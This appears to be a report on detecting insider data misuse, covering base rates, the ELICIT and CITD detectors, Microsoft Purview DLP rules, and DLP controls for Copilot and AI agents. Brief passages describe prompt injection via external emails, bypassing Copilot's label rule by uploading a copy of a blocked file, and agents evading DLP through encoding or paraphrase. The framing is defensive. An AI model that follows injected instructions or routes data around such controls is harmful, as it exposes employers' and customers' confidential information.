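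At a base rate of at most 1 in 1,000, no more than about 8% of the insurer's alerts are true. The audit gives no lower limit, so all the alerts could be false.

At Erbacher's rate of 12 checks an hour, checking 3,000 reads takes 250 hours. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 requires checking 30,000 reads, which takes 2,500 hours. A sample that is too small will often contain no misuse even when misuse exists. Greitzer and Ferryman calculate that if 1 person in 10,000 is a case, a sample of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of including none. They advise sampling at least half of a 100,000-person organisation.

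The calculation assumes the auditor recognises misuse. If auditors accept a plausible excuse in half of the real cases, the bound doubles to 2 in 1,000. The calculation also assumes the reads are independent, but misuse tends to cluster. According to Verizon, contributors that run data loss prevention tools find that a small group of employees commits a disproportionate share of policy violations. Suppose the insurer saves effort by auditing all 200 reads that each of 15 handlers made on one day. That is also 3,000 reads, but if a dishonest handler usually takes many files at once, the sample is closer to 15 independent observations than to 3,000. If the audit found no misuse, the upper bound would then be about 18% of handlers misusing data that day.

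A random audit is even less useful for counting the misuse that alerts miss. In the insurer's original week, one of the 9,901 reads that raised no alert was a misuse. Checking 3,000 of those reads at random would have had only a 30% chance of finding it.

### Working back from the alert rate

The alerts that an organisation already has offer a cheaper estimate. Write a for the alert rate, the share of all events that raise an alert. With b, d and f as in the precision formula, it is the sum of the true alerts and the false ones:

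a = b × d + (1 − b) × f

Solving for the base rate gives:

b = (a − f) / (d − f)

*Elicit* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) reports a detection rate of 84% and a false-positive rate of 1.5% for an insider detector that judges one user's day at a time. Suppose a company installs that detector and it flags 1.6% of user-days. The estimated base rate of misuse is then (1.6 − 1.5) / (84 − 1.5), or 0.12%, which is about one user-day in 825.

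The estimate is sensitive to small errors because it depends on the narrow gap between the alert rate of 1.6% and the false-positive rate of 1.5%. If the false-positive rate is actually 1.55%, the estimate halves to 0.06%. At 1.6% the estimate is zero, and above that it is negative, which is impossible. The detection rate matters much less, since lowering it from 84% to 74% raises the estimate only to 0.14%. Over 100,000 user-days (about 65 working days at a company of 1,550 people), chance alone could move the alert rate up or down by as much as 0.08 percentage points, which is most of the gap.

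A worse problem is that researchers usually measure the false-positive rate by running the detector on ordinary employees and counting every alert as false. If some of those employees were misusing data, the alerts they triggered are included in the 1.5%, and the formula subtracts them along with the false alerts. At best, the result estimates how much more misuse there is at the new company than at the company where the detector was tested. The method works when misuse is common enough to raise the alert rate well above the false-positive rate, and insider misuse probably isn't that common.

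### ELICIT and need-to-know

Maloof and Stephens built their detector, ELICIT, to catch people who break the need-to-know rule, which says staff should read only what their duties require. They were thinking of cases like Leandro Aragoncillo's. The FBI arrested Aragoncillo, an intelligence analyst who had allegedly printed or downloaded 101 classified documents about the Philippines, a subject outside his assignments.

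Researchers put sensors on the internal network of a large company for 284 days and turned the traffic into 91 million events, such as reading a file, searching or printing. For 83% of the events, the traffic did not show who was responsible. The researchers inferred many of the missing names from other events on the same machine at about the same time. Two network engineers checked 100 of these inferences and agreed with 99. The researchers then added the company's information on each person's job title, department, floor, projects and email contacts.

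ELICIT runs 76 small detectors, each testing one guess about what insiders do. One looks for searches on sensitive words such as "proprietary". Another compares the number of documents someone opened in 15 minutes with that person's own past activity. A third looks for files taken from colleagues with whom the user shares no department, project or email contact. A fourth flags printing on another floor, where nobody would recognise that the document is unrelated to the user's job. None of these is much evidence on its own. For example, staff sent about 5% of their 34,279 print jobs to other floors over six weeks.

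ELICIT therefore combines the results of its 76 detectors. Three experts on real insider cases estimated how likely a malicious insider and an innocent employee were to do each of the 76 things detected. ELICIT uses these estimates and each detector's false-alarm rate to calculate a daily score between 0 and 1 for every user. The score is meant to be the probability that the user is a malicious insider, and a score above 0.5 raises an alert.

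To test ELICIT, a red team (colleagues playing the insiders) acted out thefts modelled on public espionage cases, using their own accounts on the live network. The team that built ELICIT did not know the scenarios in advance. The six thefts in the results involved 19 days of activity, and ELICIT flagged the thief on 16 of them (84%). It also flagged an average of 23 other people a day out of 1,548 (1.5%).

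On a day when exactly one of the 1,548 users is guilty, ELICIT would raise on average 0.84 true alerts and about 23 false ones, so its precision would be about 3.5%. If an insider is active on five of 250 working days, analysts would get about four true alerts and 5,750 false ones over the year, and precision would fall to 0.07%.

These results also show that the score is not a real probability. If it were, at least half of the people scoring above 0.5 would be insiders. This is probably because ELICIT counts each of the 76 activities as independent evidence, although a job that involves reading widely can explain several of them at once.

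The ranking of the scores identified the thief much better than their size did. On 15 of the 16 days when ELICIT caught the thief, the thief had the highest or second-highest score in the company. An analyst who checked only the top two names each day would have made about a twelfth as many checks and missed the thief on one of those 16 days. This rule was chosen after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data. Even if it holds, only about four of the 500 alerts (0.8%) in the year with one insider would be true.

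The 84% is uncertain because it rests on only 19 days. The true figure could lie anywhere from about 60% to 97%, and the range should be wider because several days belong to the same theft. ELICIT missed one theft entirely. The thief took software from an internal store, and the developers had written detectors for documents. Maloof and Stephens left two more red-team thefts out of the results because a wrong setting on a user's machine had sent the traffic around the sensors. Leaving them out is fair when judging the scoring method, but for a company that wants to know how many thieves it would catch, those two thefts are also misses, and ELICIT caught five out of eight instead of five out of six.

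Administrative employees were 10% of users but accounted for 39% of ELICIT's false alarms, because their work involves a lot of activity across many departments. If they were also 10% of the people active each day, ELICIT wrongly flagged about 6% of them daily and 1% of everyone else. A company with a larger share of administrators would therefore have a higher false-positive rate with the same software.

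Maloof and Stephens accept the false alarms in order to catch spies. They report that analysts could clear innocent people quickly because ELICIT showed each person's history and job, and they note that a missed spy may damage national security. A precision well under 1% can justify a short check when the possible loss is so large compared with the effort of checking.

### A trial in three companies

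The thieves in the ELICIT test were real people on a real network, but they had been planted. Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022), in *Insider-threat detection*, tried to find insiders whom nobody had planted. They installed an Oxford University tool called CITD in three multinational companies and ran each trial for six months.

CITD raises one kind of alert when someone breaks a fixed rule, for example by sending large attachments to a private email address. It raises a second kind when a user's activity on a given day differs from their past activity, and a third when the pattern of a user's alerts is unusual. The table covers the second and third kinds.

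| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | IT services | Energy | Energy |
| Users | 4,330 | 19,786 | 33,542 |
| Alerts per day | 356 | 3,713 | 2,350 |
| Alerts per 100 users per day | 8 | 19 | 7 |
| Insiders found | None | One, staged by the company | Unknown |

A user can raise several alerts in a day, so the last rates are not false-positive rates per user-day, but they are still far above ELICIT's 1.5 flagged people per 100. Erola and colleagues say they switched on many overlapping checks to see which were useful. At company B, just the checks aimed at the staged cases raised 378 alerts a day. Erola and colleagues consider about 300 a day reasonable for a company with more than 20,000 employees. Reviewing 300 alerts at 12 an hour would take 25 hours, or three to four analysts working on them full-time.

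Company B's security staff acted out eight insider attacks, and CITD found one of them. CITD could not have detected the other seven, because either the company had not supplied the relevant logs or the attack fell in the two months CITD used to learn what was normal. With only one detectable attack, the test gives almost no information about the detection rate. But the seven misses, like ELICIT's misrouted traffic, suggest that insiders often escape because the data about them never reaches the detector.

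The attacker whom CITD found was the only person at company B with more than two high-severity alerts in a single day. But company A's experience suggests that the number of alerts per person is not a reliable rule for sorting them. The employee with the most alerts there had triggered email, file and USB-device checks within two days, which looked like someone copying data out. The company's analysts investigated and found an unusual work schedule. Another employee had decrypted more than 35,000 files. The analysts were alarmed that they had not noticed, then learned that the person had been copying non-sensitive files between drives for legitimate reasons.

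Company A had no known insiders, so every alert that its analysts cleared counted as false. For privacy reasons, company C did not let its analysts comment on individual alerts. The trial therefore produced neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. Erola and colleagues also tested only whether flagged behaviour was abnormal. For ethical reasons, they did not try to establish whether anyone was guilty.

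Its most useful finding is that honest employees quite regularly depart far from their usual behaviour. On artificial data, a threshold of three standard deviations from a user's average had kept alerts manageable, but in the companies it did not. If behaviour followed a bell curve, deviations of more than three standard deviations would be roughly a hundredth as common as those between one and three. At company A they were more than twice as common. CITD combines several measures into each score, so this comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to support the finding. Settings also failed to transfer between companies. Company C's staff sent so much email that even limits looser than company A's produced many more alerts.

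### Synthetic insiders

Most researchers test on artificial data because companies rarely share their logs and can seldom say who was guilty. A common choice is CERT r4.2, from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It contains simulated logs of logons, devices, files, email and web use at a large organisation, with activity from insider attacks labelled.

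In *Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery*, Cain and Beadles (2026) used it to test an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds an approximation of it. They trained the network only on normal days, so it learned to rebuild those well. A day that it rebuilds badly is probably unusual, so they used the size of the error as the anomaly score.

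Cain and Beadles represent each day as a grid of 24 hours by 12 measures of activity. Most cells are zero because people are inactive most of the time, so much of what a standard autoencoder learns is how to reproduce zeros. They added a second grid that records only whether there was any activity in each cell. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.23 to 0.71, and nearly all of the gain came from the second grid, so the timing and type of activity were more useful for detecting insiders than the amount. The area fell to 0.28 with half-day windows instead of whole days.

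The comparison between the two networks is sound, since both used the same data. The 0.71 is harder to use because the base rate in the test was artificially high. Cain and Beadles trained and tested only on simulated users who carry out an attack at some point, and kept only attacks lasting between one day and a week. They did this to detect changes in one person's behaviour rather than differences between people. They acknowledge that this does not model a setting where nobody knows beforehand who will attack. A real company has to run its detector on everyone, including the large majority who never do anything wrong.

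Precision can fall sharply when malicious activity is rarer than it was in the test. Suppose that one user-day in ten is malicious in the test, and that 70% of the alerts at one threshold are true. The odds form of Bayes' rule then gives a likelihood ratio of 21. With one guilty user among 1,548, the same threshold would have a precision of about 1.3%. The actual share of malicious days in the test may differ from one in ten. When Cain and Beadles grouped days into six-day sequences, about 13% of the sequences contained an attack.

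The paper also reports a threshold at which the detector caught some attacks with no false alarms. The shortcut for audits applies here too. If the detector flags none of 1,000 innocent user-days in a test, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. With 1,548 users, that rate would produce four or five false alerts a day.

Simulating more users would correct the base rate but would not make the behavior more realistic. Simulated employees behave in ways their designers thought of, and the Oxford trial found that real employees are more erratic. Simulated attackers can also differ from everyone else in ways unrelated to attacking. Greitzer and Ferryman describe an extreme example of this problem with real text, from a test of whether word use reveals a risky personality. Researchers added writings by six notorious people, including the spy Aldrich Ames, Benedict Arnold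 and Adolf Hitler, to the emails of 167 senders, and those six scored highest for neuroticism. But a program that could only tell an 18th-century letter or a political tract from an office email might have done equally well, and Greitzer and Ferryman concede that the added texts differed in format, period and culture.

### Health records and the reasons for opening them

Hospital auditors can check whether anything on file explains an access, rather than whether the access looks suspicious. A doctor who opens a patient's record usually has an appointment with that patient, a referral, a test to interpret or a shift on the patient's ward, and the hospital's systems contain most of these facts. The auditor sets aside every access that such a care relationship explains and examines the rest. The monitoring system that flagged the 444 employees worked on this principle, since none of them belonged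 to the patient's treatment team.

An example with invented figures shows why this helps. Suppose a hospital's staff open 100,000 records a day and ten of those openings are misuse, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Appointment and ward data explain 97% of all openings, including one of the ten misuses. That leaves 3,000 unexplained openings, nine of which are misuse, so the base rate among them is 3 in 1,000, thirty times the original rate. If the hospital then ran an anomaly detector with the insurer's likelihood ratio of 90 on only the unexplained openings, about 21% of the alerts would be true, compared with 0.9% if it ran the detector on everything. This assumes that the detector works equally well on unexplained openings, which may not hold because they are likely to be odd in other ways too.

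The benefit depends on how complete the hospital's records are. A specialist who gives a colleague informal advice, or a nurse sent to an understaffed ward for one night, has a good reason to open a patient's record, but that reason may not appear in any system. The warning email in the hospital study told employees that they had opened a record "without a known work-related purpose", and some of them may have had a purpose that the hospital hadn't recorded. Recording more kinds of reasons would remove more innocent openings from the list. If the hospital's data explained 99% of openings instead of 97%, and still explained only one of the misuses, the list would shrink from 3,000 openings to 1,000 and the share of misuse would triple.

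A care relationship can also hide misuse. A nurse who reads a neighbour's psychiatric history out of curiosity appears to have a legitimate reason if the neighbour is a patient on her ward. The insurer would have the same problem if it excluded reports on a handler's own claims from its alerts. This would have prevented the alert on the handler who worked late for a sick colleague, provided that her manager had entered the cover arrangement in the system, but it would also have prevented an alert on a handler who sold reports from her own caseload.

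## How data-loss-prevention tools recognise data and respond

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools start with the content that someone is copying, emailing or pasting, whereas hospital auditors start with the person who opened a record and check whether that person had a reason to. A DLP tool can raise a false alert by misclassifying harmless text as sensitive, or by correctly identifying sensitive data in a transfer that the organisation had authorised.

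### One spreadsheet, from text to response

Suppose a claims handler emails a spreadsheet of storm payments to a loss adjuster, an outside specialist who assesses damage for insurers. The insurer uses Microsoft Purview, the DLP suite for Microsoft 365, whose matching rules Microsoft publishes. The check has six steps:

1. The software extracts the text from the attachment. It can't do this if the file is locked with a password, and a scanned page yields nothing unless the tool can also recognise characters in images.
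2. It searches the text for sensitive content. According to Microsoft, Purview uses keywords, text patterns, validation functions, supporting evidence close to a match, and machine learning.
3. It gives each match a confidence level, which depends on how much supporting evidence it found.
4. It counts the matches. One card number may belong to a customer's query, while several hundred suggest that someone has exported a database.
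5. It checks the context: who is sending the file, whether the recipient is outside the company, and which sensitivity label (a tag such as "Confidential") the file carries.
6. It responds as the rule specifies, for example by warning the handler or blocking the email.

One of Microsoft's example rules combines several of these conditions. It applies when someone emails 95 social security numbers to a recipient outside the organisation.

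The items that a rule checks depend on where the data is. In email, Purview scans only new messages. In SharePoint, Microsoft's file store, it also scans existing files, so a new rule can raise alerts about documents that nobody has touched for years. Alert rates for emails and for stored files are therefore based on different events.

A match's confidence score reflects only the evidence in the text, while the probability that the match is right also depends on the base rate. Microsoft's *Sensitive information type entity definitions* equates low confidence with a score of 65 or below, medium with 75 and high with 85. These scores are easy to mistake for probabilities, and Microsoft's *Sensitive information types in Exchange Server* describes one rule as "75% confident". Suppose two companies see the same score from a rule that recognises every card number and wrongly accepts one in ten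 other digit strings. At a card issuer where half of all such strings are card numbers, 91% of the matches are right. At a parcel company where only one in 10,000 is a card number, 0.1% of the matches are right.

### What each matching method gets wrong

The simplest method is to match a pattern of characters, but these patterns are often very loose. The Exchange Server page defines a US bank routing number as nine digits beginning with 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 or 8, with no checksum. Seven in ten random nine-digit strings fit this pattern, so the rule relies almost entirely on its other condition, a related keyword within 300 characters. The pattern in Microsoft's *France national ID card (CNI)* accepts any twelve digits and some mixtures of letters and digits. Purview gives such a match only low confidence, even with a keyword nearby.

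Exact matching compares the text with a table of the organisation's own data. Suppose an insurer loads 200,000 customers' card numbers into the table, usually in scrambled form to protect them if the table leaks. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit strings, so if a million random ones passed through the tool, the chance of at least one false match would be about 1 in 50,000. Short values produce far more false matches. If the table held 200,000 six-digit policy numbers, one in five random six-digit strings would match. The insurer could require the customer's surname to appear near the number, though surnames such as Young and Price are also ordinary words. Exact matching misses any data not in the table, such as the card numbers of non-customers and of customers who joined after the last update.

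Document fingerprints extend the same idea to whole texts. The software cuts a protected document into short overlapping runs of words, stores a code for each run, and measures how many of those codes an outgoing document shares. It can recognise a contract after someone has changed the title and deleted two pages. Shared wording causes false matches. For example, a blank claim form may match a completed one that the insurer has fingerprinted, because most of the text is the same. The software can also miss a rewritten document, since changing a few words in each sentence breaks most of the runs.

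A trained classifier learns to recognise a type of document from examples, so it can detect a medical report that nobody has registered. It can also mistakenly flag a leaflet about back pain because the leaflet uses much of the same vocabulary. Its error rates depend on the training examples. For instance, a classifier trained on one hospital's reports may partly have learned to recognise that hospital's letterhead.

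A rule based on sensitivity labels checks the label that a person or another program attached to a file, not the file's content, so any labelling mistakes affect its results. If staff label only 70 of every 100 sensitive files, the rule can catch at most 70% of them. It will also flag files that aren't sensitive if staff label everything "Confidential" to be safe.

### A million order numbers

Card numbers are easier to recognise than most data because they include a check digit. Issuers choose the last digit so that the number passes the Luhn checksum. The checksum doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. For the short number 5231, the sum is 1 + 6 + 2 + 1 = 10, so it passes. If someone mistypes it as 5241, the sum is 12 and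 the check fails.

The checksum catches typing errors well but is a weak test of whether a number is a card number. For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes. If an online shop sends out a million 16-digit order numbers, about 100,000 of them will pass, whether the shop generates them at random or in sequence. The 15-digit IMEI number that identifies a mobile phone always passes because it includes a Luhn check digit, so every phone-theft claim at an insurer contains a number that passes.

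Microsoft's 2024 definition *Credit card number* classifies a string of 14 to 19 digits that passes the Luhn test as a low-confidence match. The match becomes high-confidence if a card-related keyword or an expiry date appears within 300 characters. The definition excludes reserved test numbers, so an administrator who tests the rule with one will see no match and may wrongly conclude that the rule is broken.

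The table shows how the shop's false matches fall as a rule gets more conditions. The figures assume that order numbers are random and, for the last row, that one in ten has a card-related word nearby.

| Condition added | Order numbers still matching | Genuine cards it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 digits | 1,000,000 | Cards of other lengths, such as 15-digit American Express cards |
| Luhn checksum | 100,000 | Mistyped or partly masked numbers |
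| Visa or Mastercard prefix | 20,000 | Other brands, and ranges issued after the rule was written |
| Card-related word within 300 characters | 2,000 | Bare lists of numbers |

The prefix is the group of leading digits that identifies the issuer. Visa numbers begin with 4, and Mastercard numbers with 51 to 55 or 2221 to 2720. A fifth of all possible 16-digit strings begin with one of these prefixes. Real order numbers are rarely random, though, so the prefix check removes every false match if the shop's numbers all begin with 9, and none if they all begin with 4.

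The keyword condition is less dependable than the table suggests, because order confirmations often mention how the customer paid. If every confirmation had "Paid by Visa" near the order number, all 20,000 false matches would remain. Microsoft's keyword list also includes "transaction number" and "reference number", so a string that follows either phrase and passes the checksum can become a high-confidence card match.

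harish93 (2025), in *Microsoft Default Credit Card Number is not working effectively*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, complained of exactly this kind of error. The rule was flagging transaction numbers, tracking numbers, receipt numbers and even Microsoft's own support tickets. Another user advised accepting only high-confidence matches, narrowing the 300 characters to 64, requiring two keywords instead of one, and excluding words such as "tracking" and "receipt". The first suggestion would not help where the text calls the number a "transaction number", since that phrase is what raises the confidence. Administrators can't edit the built-in definition, but Practical 365's *New Interface and New Capabilities Make It Easier to Manage Sensitive Information* explains that they can copy it and change the copy. The post is one customer's complaint and gives no error rate. Microsoft's definition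 doesn't give one either, so a company has to measure the rule on its own traffic.

An instance threshold requires a minimum number of matches in one document. ADMIN Magazine reported in 2023 that Microsoft's tool by default treated one to nine matches as a low count and more than ten as a high count, and that administrators usually wrote a separate rule for each. A threshold of ten removes nearly all false matches in ordinary emails, which contain one or two order numbers. But a spreadsheet of 1,000 order numbers has about 20 false matches even after the checksum and prefix checks, so it still crosses the threshold. The share of numbers that pass the checksum would be a better guide than the count, because nearly all genuine card numbers pass and only a tenth of order numbers do.

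The threshold also misses anyone who sends nine card numbers at a time. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring Triage Process for AI DLP Alerts* describes a partial remedy, an aggregate alert that adds up matches over hours or days.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how these conditions combine. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 16-digit strings leaving the shop is a genuine card number. The checksum has a likelihood ratio of 10, so about 1% of the strings that pass it are genuine card numbers. If all the genuine cards are Visa or Mastercard, the prefix multiplies the odds by 5. If 90% of genuine card numbers have a keyword nearby, compared with 10% of the remaining order numbers, the keyword multiplies the odds by 9. About 31% of the strings that meet all three conditions are then genuine card numbers, though the shop may have had good reason to send them.

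### Correct matches on legitimate transfers

A tool can't determine whether a transfer was authorised just by matching data more accurately. In the security operations centre that Yang and colleagues studied, 49% of alerts correctly matched activity that had a business reason. DLP is prone to the same problem because companies send sensitive data to outsiders as part of their work.

Suppose the insurer's handlers send 10,000 emails a week to outside addresses, and 300 of these contain medical information. The handlers are authorised to send 297 of the 300, mostly to doctors who assess claims, and the other three are misuse. A DLP tool flags all 300, along with 100 other emails that it misclassifies, such as ones with the leaflet about back pain attached. Only three of its 400 alerts are for misuse, a precision of 0.75%. A tool that never misclassified an email would raise precision only to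 1%.

Information about the recipient helps much more. Suppose the insurer keeps a list of approved doctors, and 280 of the authorised emails go to them. Excluding those addresses leaves 17 authorised emails and up to three misuses, so precision with perfect matching would be at most 15%. But the tool would then miss misuse in emails to approved doctors, such as when a handler attaches the wrong patient's report. If one of the three misuses were of this kind, the tool would raise 19 alerts, two of them true.

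Security staff seldom know which transfers are routine, so Microsoft advises organisations to ask the people who run each business process which uses of sensitive data to allow. The resulting list serves the same purpose in DLP as appointment data does in a hospital, and it is useful only to the extent that it is accurate and complete.

### From a log entry to quarantine

Purview records all the activity it monitors in an audit log. For an outgoing email, it can also show the sender a pop-up warning (a "policy tip"), block the email but let the sender override the block by giving a reason, or block it outright. It can move a stored sensitive file to quarantine.

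The best response depends on precision and on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a leaked email costs the insurer £5,000. The other figures in the table are also invented. The last column applies the rule that an alert is worth acting on when the odds of misuse exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the loss avoided.

| Response to an email | Cost of a false alarm | Share of leaks stopped | Best choice when precision is |
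|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | £0 | 0% | below 0.02% |
| Warn the sender | £0.50 | 50% | 0.02% to 0.3% |
| Block, with an override | £5 | 80% | 0.3% to 16% |
| Block outright | £200 | 100% | above 16% |

An outright block would save money compared with doing nothing if precision is above about 4%. It becomes the best choice only when precision reaches 16%, because an override stops four in five leaks and costs much less when the alert is false. The override is best for the insurer's medical emails, where precision is between 1% and 15%.

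Quarantine requires even higher precision if many people use the file. If wrongly removing a shared claims folder costs £1,000 in lost work, and correctly removing it prevents a £5,000 leak, quarantine is worthwhile only when precision is above about 17%.

The table is based on the assumption that most leaks are accidents. A warning helps someone who has chosen the wrong address, but a thief will dismiss it or type a false reason into the override box. Microsoft's *Data loss prevention overview* said that the product helps prevent accidental sharing and that a sufficiently determined user will find another way. Texas A&M University's *Data Loss Prevention* tells staff that the same product also protects against intentional theft. Microsoft's more modest description is safer for planning. If a warning with an override stopped only 10% of leaks because most were deliberate, an outright block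 would be the better choice at a precision of about 4% or higher.

Practical 365 gives the example of a rule that blocks high-confidence matches and only warns about weaker ones. This is sensible when most false alerts come from misread content, but it fails for the insurer's emails to doctors. There the software correctly identifies a medical report with high confidence, so a block based on confidence alone would stop the work the insurer most needs its handlers to do.

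An organisation can estimate a rule's precision before the rule blocks anything. Purview's simulation mode runs a rule on real content without applying its actions. The insurer could run its medical rule this way for a month, check a random sample of the matches, and use the result to choose a response. Simulation can't measure the miss rate. It can also overstate the number of matches, because the setting that normally lets one rule stop later rules from running has no effect in simulation.

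### Rules for AI assistants

An employee who asks an AI assistant to summarise a file exposes its contents to a model without emailing or copying anything, so rules for emails and USB drives do not cover it. Microsoft has extended Purview to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files as well as from the web. An administrator can set rules that:

- refuse to answer a prompt that contains a chosen type of sensitive data, such as a card number
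- answer the prompt from company data but keep it out of web searches
- prevent Copilot from processing files and emails that carry a chosen label.

The two prompt rules use the same kinds of definition as the rules for email and can produce the same errors. A handler who pastes a 16-digit payment reference into a prompt may get no answer because the reference looks like a card number. Microsoft seems aware of the risk, since it says its default policy for Copilot prompts starts in simulation mode and only logs matches. When a rule blocks Copilot from using content, the message can now include a link to the employer's own guidance, a change that Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, calls small but important. The link makes a false alarm less disruptive if the employee can find out what to do next without calling the help desk.

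The label rule addresses a different problem, which is that Copilot can retrieve anything the user has permission to open, and employees often have more permissions than they need. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) describes an analyst who can still read a library of board papers because somebody added a project group three years earlier. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, the answer draws on those papers. The label rule keeps their content out of the answer but does not change the analyst's own access.

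The rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. Copilot may also still list a blocked file among its citations, which can reveal a title such as "Redundancy plan". Purview does not scan files that users upload with a prompt, so an employee can get round the rule by uploading a copy of a blocked file. In February 2026, Techzine's *Copilot krijgt minder toegang tot gevoelige Office-documenten* reported that Microsoft planned to extend the rule by the end of April to Office files stored on a user's own computer.

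Unlabelled files are probably the largest gap, since the rule has nothing to match. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* warns that protection will be incomplete at organisations that have not classified and labelled their data well. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a partial remedy that Microsoft plans for Cowork, another of its AI tools. The new control, which Microsoft expects to release in January 2027, would exclude files and emails that Purview has classified as sensitive, even if they have no label. This would catch files that staff forgot to label, but it would also introduce the content classifier's false matches to a rule that had depended only on labels.

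Bertram compares the label rule with stronger controls that have side effects. A company can encrypt a file and withhold the right to extract its text, which blocks Copilot everywhere but also prevents people from copying passages. It can also use a label setting that stops Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook from sending content to Microsoft for analysis. This setting disables Copilot in those four programs, but Copilot can still reach the file through Teams or its own chat window. The setting also disables the pop-up DLP warnings there, because they depend on the same analysis.

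Other controls limit what reaches the assistant from outside. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview option, off by default, that keeps external or untrusted emails out of Copilot's source material. It would reduce the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads. If an insurer turned it on, however, Copilot could not use most customers' emails, because they come from external addresses.

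### The Copilot fault of early 2026

For at least 20 days in early 2026, Copilot summarised emails that the label rule should have kept from it. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft's service advisory of 3 February (CW1226324), quoted in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), attributes it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders did not seem to be affected. Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February. Nobody outside Microsoft knows when the fault began. It may always have existed or come in with a later change.

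The direct harm was probably limited. According to Techzine, Microsoft said that only users already permitted to see the emails could have received the summaries, and it conceded that Copilot had not behaved as intended. An employee's sent mail is mostly the employee's own writing, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include earlier emails in the thread, so Copilot could also have read confidential text from other people.

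The control failed because the software did not apply the companies' rule in two folders, even though the rule and the labels were correct. Neither a better classifier nor more careful labelling would have prevented this. Similarly, ELICIT and CITD missed thefts because the relevant data never reached the detector. A detection rate measured on a test set does not account for misses of this kind unless the test covers every place where the data is kept.

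A simple test can find such faults. The article's author sent an email about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it Confidential, and asked Copilot about the project. The fix had already reached his account, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. A company that ran this test in each mail folder, and again after each major update, would have had a good chance of finding the fault on its own.

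### Data that an agent has rewritten

The label rule acts before a model reads a file. Once an agent has read the file, a DLP tool has to recognise the data in what the agent writes, even though agents routinely rewrite what they read.

Suppose the insurer's agent reads a medical report stating that a claimant "underwent lumbar discectomy in March 2024", and tells a builder by email that the claimant can't move furniture because of her back surgery. The email reveals her operation to the builder, but it contains no identity number for a pattern to match and shares no run of words with the report for a fingerprint to match. It carries no label unless the software copies the report's label to everything the agent writes from it. A trained classifier has the best chance of catching the email, but one short remark about surgery in an email about furniture looks very different from the medical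 reports the classifier learned from.

Combining data can defeat a rule even when nothing is reworded. If an agent puts a claimant's street, age and occupation from three separate tables into one message, neighbours may be able to work out who the claimant is. None of the three facts would trigger a rule on its own, and a rule that counts card numbers or medical terms would find none in the message.

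Encoding hides even data that a pattern would easily match. Base64, a common way of representing files as plain text, turns 5231 into "NTIzMQ==", which contains no digits to check with the Luhn formula. A DLP tool can decode Base64 before it searches, but it can't try every compression, encryption or home-made code.

Both people and AI agents can encode or paraphrase data, which makes misuse harder to detect. A person who encodes card numbers before emailing them is probably trying to hide something, but an agent may encode a file only because the receiving software requires it, or paraphrase it because the user asked for a summary. Rewriting is therefore weak evidence of misuse by an agent.

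Neelakrishnan (2026), in *Why Your DLP Policies Fall Short*, argues that DLP tools also inspect the wrong places. They usually check data as it leaves the organisation, in an email or an upload, but an agent may pass it to another agent inside the company, and existing tools cannot read the text a model is working with. She recommends inspecting agents' outputs as if they were emails, and tagging sensitive data before any agent can retrieve it. Her article is based on industry experience and contains no measurements. Tagging should hold up better than inspecting outputs, because it happens while the data is still in its original form. Inspecting outputs would catch an agent that copies a card number into a message, but not the email about back surgery.

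Vendors have begun to place checks inside the agents' own software. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* (2026) describes a product that connects to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and to the gateways that carry agents' requests. The product infers the purpose of the user's task, compares each action with that purpose and with earlier actions, and then reviews the whole session. If it finds a risk, it can alert the security team, mask the sensitive data or block the action. Masking is useful because the agent can still finish a summary with the card numbers blanked out.

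Checking a task's purpose is meant to prevent an error that better matching can't fix, an alert on a legitimate transfer whose data was correctly identified. Bedrock Data's chief executive says that in early deployments the riskiest activity often matched no existing policy. If that is typical, more accurate definitions of card numbers would not have helped those customers much. But these are a vendor's claims, and the announcement gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. The method also depends on how much the user's request reveals. Software can check the recipient and the document against a request such as "Send Dr Shah the report on claim 4417", but not against "Deal with the storm claims".

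## What reviewers do with alerts that are mostly false

Whatever method an organisation uses to detect misuse, most of its alerts go to a person who has to judge which ones are real. That person has limited time, so how much misuse the organisation catches depends on the review as well as the detector.

### More alerts than hours

Suppose the insurer's detector raises 120 alerts a day and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take ten hours, but the insurer's one analyst has six hours a day for alerts, so he checks 72 and leaves 48. After 20 working days, 960 alerts are waiting. If he always takes the oldest first, he is still checking alerts from day 12 and falls further behind every day, so a handler who is stealing reports can carry on for longer before anyone looks.

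The analyst might instead drop the backlog each evening and pick from the new alerts at random. He would then read only 60% of them, so although the detector flags 90% of misuse, the insurer would catch only 54%. If he also wrongly cleared one in ten of the true alerts he read, it would catch 49%. Ranking the alerts would reduce the loss if it put most of the true ones near the top.

A more sensitive detector can lead the insurer to catch less misuse. Suppose a looser setting flags 95% of misuse but doubles the alerts to 240 a day. The analyst still reads 72, which is now 30% of them, so the real detection rate falls to about 29%. That is about half the previous rate, even though the detector would do better in a test.

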